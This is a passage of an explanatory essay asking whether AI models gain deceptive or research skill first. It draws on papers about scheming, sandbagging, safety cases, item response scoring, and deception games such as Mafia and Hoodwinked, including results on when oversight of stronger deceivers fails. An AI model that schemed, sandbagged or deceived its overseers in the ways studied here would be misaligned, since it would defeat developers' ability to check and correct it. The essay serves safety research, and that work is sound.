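# Can deception and research be ranked by difficulty for AI models?

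## What it means to call one capability harder than another

AI safety researchers disagree about whether AI models will become skilled at research or at deception first. Research skill is how well a model produces correct new results on open questions, from routine experiments to work at the level of top experts. Deceptive skill is how well a model deceives when it tries, whether or not it would try unprompted. The order matters because several plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of the safety work. If models can do valuable research well before they can deceive their supervisors, developers will have time to use that research to address later, larger risks. If models become competent at deception first, those doing the safety work may already be undermining it.

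Deception here means strategic deception, which is deliberately causing false beliefs in others as a step in a plan. Its most feared form is scheming, in which a model appears to comply while covertly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

### Why the order matters

In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) Plans like this rest on a guess about difficulty. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, which rejects the approach, explains the reasoning behind it: AI research is a narrower task than general intelligence, so an AI with expert research skills could arrive early and solve alignment before anyone deploys something more general. *How do we (more) safely defer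 to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, relies explicitly on the order in which capabilities emerge. It recommends handing safety work over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability that the work requires, because weaker AIs are less likely to be schemers. It also concedes that nobody knows exactly which skills the handover needs.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects any AI capable of causing a loss of human control to be capable of top-level alignment research as well, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He concludes that somebody will probably have research-capable AIs for at least some period before a loss of control. But this is a claim about takeover, and a model might deceive its developers long before it could take over. Rogero (2025), in *We won’t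 get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, denies that there will be such a period, but successful rebellion also takes more than lying well. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, scheming becomes a serious concern at about the point where AIs become very useful for safety work.

Whether deception or research is harder also affects how developers can argue that a model is safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe in a given setting. The simplest version argues that the model lacks the awareness and reasoning that scheming requires. A developer could use that argument for an AI that does research only if research skill arrives before the ability to scheme. Otherwise, the developer has to show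 that a capable schemer could do no serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it. The AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research worries about such a system, which its *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) calls the "First Automated Researcher". This AI could keep AI progress going without any human who deeply understands the advances, at a scale that people can no longer supervise. If it schemed, it could pass its goals on to its successors.

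### How broad both skills are

"Research" and "scheming" each cover more than one task. Carlsmith's target is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a clear metric, such as a model's error in predicting text. Some resembles ordinary science, where people can check arguments against experiments and mathematics. The rest he calls conceptual research, such as formalising what an agent is, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith is not sure that conceptual research is the hardest kind to automate. He worries mainly that people will be unable to evaluate it, and he already finds leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

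Scheming is at least as mixed. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), lists three requirements:

- situational awareness: the model understands that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and how the world works in general;
- beyond-episode goals: the model cares about consequences that come after the episode, the stretch of activity over which training rewards it;
- a power-motivated strategy: the model aims at reward during the episode because it believes that this will later bring more power to itself or to other AIs, and so serve those longer-term goals.

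Carlsmith calls situational awareness "a capability like any other" and thinks testers can break it into parts, such as whether a model can distinguish between inputs from different stages of training. The other two requirements for scheming concern a model's goals and its reasons for behaving well. A model could have all the skills needed for scheming and never scheme, because it has no long-term goal that scheming would serve.

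A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is how often it does something without being instructed to. Balesni and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, multiplying the probability that an AI can scheme by the probability that it will scheme if it can. A ranking by difficulty concerns only capability.

Separating ability from propensity also clarifies a view that Carlsmith reports hearing, "if science then scheming", which holds that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default. Part of the argument, that such science requires a situationally aware planner with long-term goals, is about ability. Carlsmith doubts this part. An AI can contribute to a field with distant aims by doing short, bounded tasks, and it is not clear how much a model running interpretability experiments (studies of a model's internal workings)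 needs to know about its own situation. The rest of the argument is that any AI of this kind would choose to scheme, and measuring difficulty cannot settle that because it is a claim about propensity.

Even deception without long-term goals takes many forms. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven things a model can mislead people about, including the outside world, its own abilities and its objectives, and three ways of misleading: stating falsehoods, leaving out what matters, and framing true statements so that they mislead. Its definition of deception is broader than strategic deception because it includes false outputs that serve no plan. Of the 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) the paper surveys, all test the stating of falsehoods, 18% test omission, and three touch on misleading framing. A ranking based on existing tests would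 therefore provide much more evidence about fabrication than about deception that involves no false statements.

### Three claims that people run together

"Deception is harder than research" can mean that people find deception harder, that it appears in later models than research does, or that a model needs more ability to reach a given success rate at deception than at research. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Almost no one can multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator does it instantly, so difficulty for people is weak evidence about difficulty for machines.

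The order in which capabilities appear depends on what developers work on. Carlsmith observes that AIs are generally much better at tasks where developers have tried hard to make them good, and that automating a task can take a great deal of task-specific effort and data. A skill that requires little general ability could therefore appear late because nobody trained for it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models to do research, but good reason to train them not to deceive.

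The informal forecast *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?* shows how easily the three meanings merge. It places AI models on a single scale and describes each level by effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), an IQ equivalent, and rank among humans. A thousandfold increase in effective compute counts as 50 IQ points, and a millionfold increase as a hundred-thousandfold improvement in rank. The forecast places the automation of AI research at the level of a professional researcher, roughly the 100,000th best human, which corresponds to a trillion times the effective compute of 2025 models. It gives a 56% chance that scheming emerges at all, with 10% one level below the professional researcher, 20% at that level, and 26% above it.

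On that ladder, scheming has a one-in-ten chance of clearly coming first. But the post describes its conversions as "super-rough" and its probabilities as based on "vibes", and the probabilities also depend on how careful the developer is, which has nothing to do with difficulty. The forecast is useful as a record of what somebody expects, but it is very weak evidence that one skill needs more ability than the other.

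### Ability, difficulty, slope and pass mark

The claim about ability is the one that a measurement could test most directly, and designers of human examinations have a standard way to write it down. An item response model is a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Its usual form is the logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a high jumper, P is the chance that she clears the bar on one attempt, and b is the difficulty, here a bar height of 150 cm. Her ability, θ (theta), is the height she clears half the time. The slope, a, measures how sharply her chances rise as her ability passes the height of the bar, and exp is the exponential function. If θ is also 150, then θ − b is zero and P is 50%. A better jumper with θ = 160 clears the same bar 88% of the time if a = 0.2. On a gusty day, when luck matters more, a might fall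 to 0.05, and the same jumper would succeed only 62% of the time.

Difficulty in this sense is the ability at which success reaches one half. Often one half is the wrong standard. A coach may send only jumpers who clear the bar nine times in ten, and that requirement is a pass mark, the success rate at which one says that somebody has the capability. Solving the equation for ability at a pass mark p gives

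θ(p) = b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 50% the last term vanishes and the ability needed equals b. At 90% the coach needs a jumper 11 cm better than the bar on the calm day and 44 cm better on the gusty one, though the bar has not moved. To say that deception is harder than research at pass mark p is to say that θ(p) is larger for the deception tasks than for the research tasks. Difficulty alone decides the matter only at 50% or when the slopes are equal; with unequal slopes the two curves cross, and the order flips at some pass mark.

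The scale for an AI model's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, b, has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every θ and b, or stretching both and shrinking a to match, leaves every predicted success rate unchanged. These changes also preserve the order of difficulty, but that order is meaningful only if the tasks share a θ. Nobody can say whether clearing 150 cm in the high jump is harder than beating a decent chess player, because the ability that helps with one does nothing for the other. If research and deception draw on separate abilities, their b values are on different scales. Their difficulties can be compared only to the extent that the two abilities rise together among the models under study.

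### What a ranking has to fix

Ranking the two skills therefore requires choosing a set of tasks for each, and a deception task must specify who is being deceived. Fooling a trusting stranger once is a different test from fooling a developer who can read the model's written reasoning and rerun the same situation a thousand times. The ranking also requires choosing a population of models. If developers train the next generation heavily on research and change nothing else, research will seem to need less general ability in that generation than in the last, even though the tasks are the same.

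The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. For research at the top level, Carlsmith asks who decides what counts, given that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. For deception, a tester could count false statements, changed beliefs, or goals achieved without detection. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, it may be agreeing with what the user seems to believe, or it may have an aim that the user's false belief would serve. The statement is the same in all three cases, so a rule that scores only the statement cannot identify strategic deception.

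The pass mark deserves more attention than it usually gets, because failure does much more damage in deception than in research. Suppose a model solves a research problem in 10% of attempts, and its developers can easily recognise a correct answer. In 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A schemer that escapes notice 90% of the time has a 12% chance of escaping notice on 20 independent occasions in a row. If developers respond to a single detection by halting deployment or training the behaviour away, as the informal forecast assumes they would, a schemer needs a far higher pass mark than a researcher whose failed attempts can be discarded. The researcher's advantage shrinks in conceptual research, where nobody can easily tell good answers from bad ones.

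Last, the tester must use comparable elicitation for both capabilities, meaning the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's best performance. A model tuned for months to do research but given only a single prompt to lie will look better at research than at lying, whatever its underlying abilities. A model might also hide a skill by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about preventing this when people know which action would have demonstrated the skill. They know this in many deception tests, but much less often in research on unsolved problems.

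### The proposed scales

These choices lead to five positions on how to compare the two skills, or whether they can be compared at all. The first is to give each model a single general capability score and find what score a model needs to pass deception tasks and research tasks. The second is to order the skills by the scale of training at which each appears, although Apollo Research still treats it as an open question whether scheming follows "scaling laws", or regular relations between a model's scale and its scheming. The third is to measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and the fourth is to have people rate the difficulty of both kinds directly. The fifth, sceptical position is that no order holds for every task framing (the choice of task, opponent, scoring rule, number of attempts and pass mark), so a ranking describes the tests used and need not hold for the two skills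 in general.

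## Ranking both skills on one general capability score

AI models that do well on mathematics tests usually do well on coding, science and reading tests too. This is the strongest argument for a single scale. If one general ability drives most scores, every benchmark's difficulty can be measured by how much of that ability a model needs to score 50% on it. A tester could then give deception and research tasks to the same models and work out which kind needs more ability.

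### How closely scores rise together

Researchers look for a general ability with factor analysis, a statistical method psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It finds how few hidden variables, called factors, could explain the correlations among many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark has a correlation above 0.76 with that factor, where 1 is perfect.

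*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a similar figure for frontier models, 79.4%, and tests whether the strongest factor could be due to chance, since even random data has a strongest factor. In the real scores, this factor accounts for as much variation as 9.5 separate benchmarks, while in random data it would rarely account for more than 1.8 benchmarks' worth. None of the remaining factors is stronger than expected by chance.

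These correlations do not prove that a single faculty underlies all of a model's skills. Developers of newer models tend to use more computing power, more data and better methods all at once, which could raise many separate skills together. The cause hardly matters for ranking difficulty, as long as the skills do rise together. A more important concern is that the ten benchmarks may correlate because they test nearly the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets part of its result this way. Strong correlations among tests of knowledge, mathematics and code do not show whether skill at deception would rise with them.

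### Stitching benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the regularity into a measuring scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of them work, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same approach but rescales the numbers to make them easier to interpret. The formula is

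score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is the slope, and σ stands for the logistic curve from the previous section. Here, though, the curve predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of success on one task. The slope therefore depends on how much the tasks in the benchmark vary. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb from near zero to near 100% within a narrow range of ability. If the benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones, scores climb gradually.

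Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Overlap in which models took which tests partly makes up for the missing scores. If an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling model and a new one have both taken a hard test, the fit can compare the old model with the new one even though they have no test in common. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they provide too little overlap. A standard least-squares procedure then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

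As with any item response model, the data do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Ho and colleagues set both by assigning WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed the estimates very little.

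There is some evidence that the score reflects more than performance on the benchmarks used to calculate it. The researchers compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85), compared with 75% for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone. However, the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software tasks, and several of the 38 benchmarks already test coding, so this is only weak evidence that the score would predict something as different as lying.

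### Adding a deception benchmark

None of the 38 benchmarks tests deception, so a ranking needs new data. Comparing how often models fail at deception tasks and at research tasks would not be enough. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a failure rate depends on which models took the test. A task will look harder if only weak models have attempted it than if only the best have. A common scale corrects for this by accounting for each model's ability.

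A tester would choose models whose capability scores are already known, run both sets of tasks on them, and fit a difficulty and a slope for each set. It would be sensible to keep the capability scores fixed, because in a joint fit every new benchmark also influences them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight. Adding ten deception benchmarks to the existing 38 would make the general score partly a deception score, so deception would appear to track general ability more closely than it does.

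This example uses the published capabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the test scores are invented. "Deception" is the share of attempts in which the model makes a fixed opponent believe something false, and "research" is the share of research problems it solves.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 (C = 1.60), invented score | GPT-5 (C = 2.65), invented score | Slope α | Difficulty D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 30% | 70% | 1.61 | 2.13 |
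| Research | 10% | 60% | 2.48 | 2.49 |

To find each skill's difficulty, one first undoes the logistic function by taking ln(p / (1 − p)) of each score p. This gives −0.847 and +0.847 for deception, and −2.197 and +0.405 for research. The slope is the rise in this quantity divided by the rise in capability, which is 2.65 − 1.60 = 1.05. The slope is therefore 1.694 / 1.05, or about 1.61, for deception and 2.602 / 1.05, or about 2.48, for research. The difficulty is the capability at which the quantity reaches zero. For deception, this is halfway between the two models' capabilities, at about 2.13, because 30% and 70% are equally far from 50%. For research, it is 2.65 − 0.405 / 2.48, or about 2.49.

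Deception therefore ranks as easier than research at a 50% pass mark. The gap is 0.36 units, or about eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured for the best models. The gap depends on the pass mark because the slopes differ, and at 90% research ranks as easier.

A curve with two free parameters can always fit two scores exactly, so testing whether the curve is right requires a third model. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.28, and the fitted curves predict that it would succeed at 56% of the deception tasks and 37% of the research tasks. If it deceived its opponent only 20% of the time, general capability would be a poor guide to deceptive skill, and the deception difficulty of 2.13 would mean little. A real study would need many such checks, on models from several developers.

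A single result can also change the ranking. If GPT-5 had deceived its opponent in 50% of attempts instead of 70%, deception would have a difficulty of 2.65 and rank as harder than research. Sometimes refusing to lie could lower a model's success rate this much, even if the model were no less skilled at deception.

Testers also have to account for guessing. If the opponent guesses whether each statement is true or false, even an incompetent liar will get away with half its lies. Ho and colleagues note that scores on a multiple-choice test with four options start at about 25%, and that the difficulty then corresponds to the midpoint of the curve rather than to 50%. On a deception test where scores start at 50%, the midpoint is 75%. A tester who overlooked this would credit very weak models with half the skill.

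Finally, the difficulty of a benchmark depends on its mix of tasks. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every task in 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from its easiest to its hardest task. In ten of them, tasks would have to move by an average of at least 10% of that range to be evenly spread. Adding a hundred easy lies to a deception benchmark would lower its D without changing the skill, so the 2.13 and 2.49 in the example are specific to two particular collections of tasks.

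### Why very hard benchmarks look harder than they are

In a paper published in late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models of the time, but they thought these difficulty estimates were somewhat too high. The newest benchmarks had few high scores, so most of the data came from the flat left-hand end of the curve, where scores are close to zero whatever the exact difficulty.

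Scores near zero give only a rough estimate of difficulty. In another invented example, o1 solves 1% of a set of very hard research problems and GPT-5 solves 2%, which the formula converts to a difficulty of about 4.7. If GPT-5 solves 3% instead, the estimate falls to 3.8. That drop of 0.9 units equals more than a year and a half of frontier progress, but it could come from solving one more problem in a set of a hundred. The uncertainty is also lopsided, because scores near zero rule out a low difficulty but fit a high difficulty and an extremely high one almost equally well.

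Nearly every model could easily score near zero at first on a benchmark of research at the level of top experts, and the first estimates would then exaggerate how hard research is. The same would happen with a test of deceiving a very capable monitor. The skill with the newer and more demanding test will tend to rank as harder, and the order may change once models begin to score well on both tests.

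### Deception as a contest

The invented deception scores assumed that skill at deceiving rises with general capability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. To study how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, they had language models play games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. For each game, they gave every model one rating for evading oversight and another for overseeing.

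The ratings use the Elo system, familiar from chess. If G is the overseer's rating and H is the deceiver's, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 100 points higher than the deceiver wins 64% of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%. This is the same logistic curve, with the opponent's skill rating as the task's difficulty and the slope fixed at ln(10) / 400.

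Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a straight line with a plateau at each end:

- E = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

E is the rating in the game and g is general ability. Below g₁, a model is too weak to play sensibly, and a little more general ability doesn't change its rating. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the rating. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows. The researchers checked this pattern on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Ratings were flat among weak models, rose steadily among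 better ones, and stopped rising once models had found the winning strategy.

The best evidence on deception comes from the party game Mafia. Five villagers play against one secret member of the Mafia, who eliminates a player each night. Each day, the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The Mafia player has to lie about its role throughout, and the villagers have to detect the lie. Models improved at both roles roughly in line with their general ability, with no sign of a plateau, but they improved faster at detecting than at deceiving. In the study's other games, the benefit of general ability to the deceiver ranged from large to almost none.

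The Mafia result supports the single-scale view, since deceptive skill rises with general capability here. It also shows that such a scale needs a fixed opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has equal ratings as a villager and as the Mafia player, and that 200 extra points of general ability add 200 points to the first rating and 100 to the second. The improved model's chance of winning as the Mafia player rises from 50% to 64% against the old villagers, but falls to 36% against villagers that have improved as much as it has. The model is a better liar in both cases, but estimates of how much ability deception needs would be quite different for the two kinds of opponent.

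Detection usually fails when the deceiver has a large lead in general ability. Engels and colleagues estimate from the fitted lines that oversight in Mafia would succeed only 13.5% of the time against a model 400 points stronger, even with the best possible chain of intermediate models, each checking the next.

The study is limited as evidence about difficulty. It tested only one arrangement of players, and the villagers may have improved faster partly because there were five of them to share the gain. The models played the Mafia because they were prompted to, so the result measures their skill at deception, not their propensity to deceive. Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as what models can do, which may explain why some weaker models' results deviated from the expected line. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o,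 which is far less capable than the systems of 2026. It is unknown whether the lines stay straight at that level.

### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues describe each model's capability with a single number because that was the simplest assumption to try. They do not believe the number fully describes a model, and their data show where the assumption fails. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their capability scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark. The gap between research and deception could also vary by developer, in which case no single pair of difficulties would fit every developer's models.

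Two benchmarks can correlate weakly even when a general factor is present, so a general factor does not guarantee that skill at deception and skill at research rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds positive correlations between all pairs of the major benchmarks it examines, but the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge, is only 0.04. Some correlations in that study may rest on as few as five models, so the exact figure deserves little trust. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work that supports a similar conclusion. One study found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but another could separate language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 between comprehension and the other two.

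*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability using data from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. It tested how well each structure predicted answers it was not fitted to, scored by the chance that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). One general factor scored 0.90. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Separate factors alone also scored 0.95, but they could not explain why the benchmarks correlate, and they fitted the pattern of correlations worst of all six structures. Models therefore seem to have both general and benchmark-specific abilities. Many models on the leaderboard are variants of the same few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

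A skill's difficulty on the general scale is therefore only an average. A model at exactly the general level where deception reaches 50% could still deceive much more or less often than that, because of a specific aptitude that the general score leaves out. The larger these specific aptitudes are compared with the 0.36-unit gap in the invented example, the less a developer can learn from the gap about the next model.

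Safety benchmarks fit a single scale much less well than capability benchmarks do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 AI models to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. In the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers interpret the three factors as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of requests that are harmful in context, but say they cannot clearly decide between two factors and three.

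The individual correlations fit a single scale even less well. Models that did well on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can raise its scores on the first two benchmarks by refusing more of everything, which lowers its score on the third. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

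These results don't show that deceptive skill is separate from general capability, because none of the eight benchmarks tests strategic deception. The main truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common human misconceptions, which requires no plan to mislead anyone. Most of the others measure whether a model complies with a request, which depends heavily on what its developers trained it to do. The study is better evidence about how to design a deception benchmark. A benchmark that counts how often models lie measures a trained habit, so its results will probably resemble those of these safety tests. Counting how often the lies succeed is more likely to give results like those of a capability test, as Mafia did.

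*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ability estimated on one benchmark can predict a model's performance on another it has not taken, provided both benchmarks share the same "measurement objective". A tester could use this to check whether deception and research belong on one scale. They would estimate each model's capability from ordinary benchmarks, use it to predict the deception and research scores of models left out of the fit, and compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions were accurate for research but poor for deception, the two difficulties would not be comparable, even though the fitting software would still report a precise number for each.

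### Scores that do not rise with ability

A benchmark has a difficulty only if success on it changes with ability. Suppose that on the invented deception benchmark, GPT-4 still succeeds in 30% of attempts but GPT-5 succeeds in only 31%. The slope is then 0.045, and the curve does not reach 50% until a capability of about 20. At 0.55 units a year, that is more than thirty years of progress beyond GPT-5. If GPT-5 scores 29% instead, the two-point difference is well within the noise of most tests, but it makes the slope negative and moves the difficulty to about −17, far below WinoGrande's.

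A negative slope also changes what the number means. It becomes the ability below which models succeed more than half the time, so the formula implies that the least capable models are the best liars. Deception scores could fall as capability rises if developers trained each generation of models more thoroughly to be honest. The decline would then reflect that training, not how much ability deception requires.

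Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the same problem for single questions. If a question is too easy or too hard to separate the models, its estimated difficulty drifts towards plus or minus infinity, and the risk is greater when few models have taken the test. They dropped questions that every model answered alike and, for the rest, applied the standard remedy of assuming that extreme values are unlikely, in a mild form. Ho and colleagues use a similar assumption. This keeps the estimates finite, but where the data contain almost no information, the estimated difficulty depends more on the assumption than on the models' results. Anyone ranking deception against research should therefore first check the slope and its margin of error. If the margin includes zero, the benchmark has no usable difficulty on this scale.

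Models can get better at deception while their scores stay flat. If deceivers and detectors improve at the same rate, the deceivers' success rate stays constant from one generation to the next. To measure how much ability deception requires, testers have to use the same opponent for every model.

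## Reading the order from model scale and effective compute

The second way to rank the two skills is by how much training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, it takes for each to appear. Unlike a general capability score, training compute doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks, and anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate it without testing the model. A tester takes a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, gives them all deception and research tasks, and notes which skill appears first as the models grow. If deception appears in smaller models than research does, deception is the easier skill for that kind of training.

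### Abilities that appear at a certain scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many examples of skills that seem to appear this way. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of success against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They measured scale mainly by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

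Their figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, show the method at its best. Three-digit addition emerged at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP and addition with four or five digits at 3.1 × 10^23, about 13 times as much. The comparison is fair because the models came from one family and the questions differed only in length, but it is coarse. The first version that managed three digits had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and the next version up had 175 billion, so the longer sums could have become possible anywhere between those sizes.

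Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability emerges "is not an immutable property of the ability". Better training data, for example, can make it emerge with less compute. On one arithmetic benchmark, scores began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and about 10^23 for Google's LaMDA. If a tester took deception results from one of these model families and research results from the other, that fivefold difference could hide a real gap between the skills or create a false one.

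Teaching a model how to approach a task can greatly reduce the compute it needs to succeed. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning LaMDA models (training them further on a narrower set of examples) to write out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at only 9 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/260 of the compute at which GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers from a few examples in its prompt. The model families and measures of success differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

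A model's failure at a task can also be a misleading guide to what larger models can do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might explain this. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute of GPT-3's largest version. If a family of models fails at top-level research today, the next, larger model in that family might still succeed.

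### What early deception tests can date

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten language models on short stories to find when deception emerges. In one story, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive object. The story gives the model the answer and the goal of preventing the theft, and the model must choose which room to point out. In another, it chooses which of two boxes to label as holding the valuable item. Each story also has a harder, "second-order" version in which the burglar has learned of the planned trick. In the room story, the model then has to point to the correct room so that the burglar, who distrusts the model, looks in the other one.

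GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 98% of the simple room stories and all of the simple box stories. ChatGPT did so in 90% and 98%, respectively. GPT-2 XL, a much older model, averaged 50% over all the stories, the rate expected from guessing between two options. Hagendorff concluded that an understanding of deception had emerged in the newest models and did not exist in earlier ones.

Success on the second-order stories fell well below chance before it rose. An early GPT-3 model was close to chance at 48%, but ChatGPT scored only 6% on the room stories and 3% on the box stories. It seems to have mistaken the harder stories for the simple ones and applied the simple trick, which fails against a burglar who expects it. GPT-4 scored 12% on the room stories and 62% on the box stories. When Hagendorff added a sentence asking the models to think step by step about what everyone knew and intended,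 GPT-4's scores rose to 70% and 73%, while ChatGPT's stayed at 6% or below. GPT-4's result therefore depended heavily on the prompt, and there is no single scale at which second-order deception appeared.

These models also came from several generations with different data and training, so the study cannot separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed. The stories required little of what a schemer would need. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that Hagendorff's prompts describe who knows what and supply a goal that only deception can achieve. The model has to reason correctly from those facts, but it does not have to work out what a real opponent believes or form a deceptive aim of its own.

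Models that succeed on such stories can also fail on slightly different ones. Hagendorff wrote new stories so that models could not recall the answers, but their structure follows well-known tests of children's understanding of false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a related experiment by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the usual test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. GPT-3.5 handled this correctly, but it often still predicted the false belief when the bag was transparent. Later research traced many such errors to weak knowledge of the physical world, since the models improved when the prompt stated that a person can see through the bag.

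A game is closer to real deception because the liar has to convince other players. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), O'Gara had language models play a text-based murder mystery in which the players search a locked house for a key while one of them secretly kills the others. After a murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish. The table shows how often the players banished the killer, so a lower figure means a more successful killer.

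| Killer | Against GPT-3 Curie | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 56% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 43% | 26% |

O'Gara compared stronger and weaker models as the killer against the same opponents. The stronger model was banished less often in 18 of 24 comparisons. On average, the stronger models were banished in 36% of games and the weaker ones in 51%. The biggest improvement came between GPT-3 Curie and GPT-3.5, whichever model played the innocents. The order of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is unclear. GPT-4 was the better killer when GPT-4 also played the innocents, but GPT-3.5 was better against Curie and on most of the study's measures. Each figure comes from only 50 or 100 games, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

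A killer can avoid banishment by avoiding witnesses as well as by lying. O'Gara found that stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to kill in front of a witness. The stronger models did better mainly with players who had not seen the murder and had to rely on the discussion, which suggests that these models were more persuasive. But discussion helped the innocents overall. When GPT-3 Curie played every role, the innocents caught the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without.

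Both studies show that models could tell simple lies on request by mid-2023. Neither study gives a date for the ability to keep up a deception for weeks against developers who can read a model's reasoning. Comparing their dates with the date of the first important AI research result would therefore mean comparing an easy form of deception with a demanding form of research.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

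In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many sudden onsets come from the way researchers score answers. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If a task requires L correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is roughly

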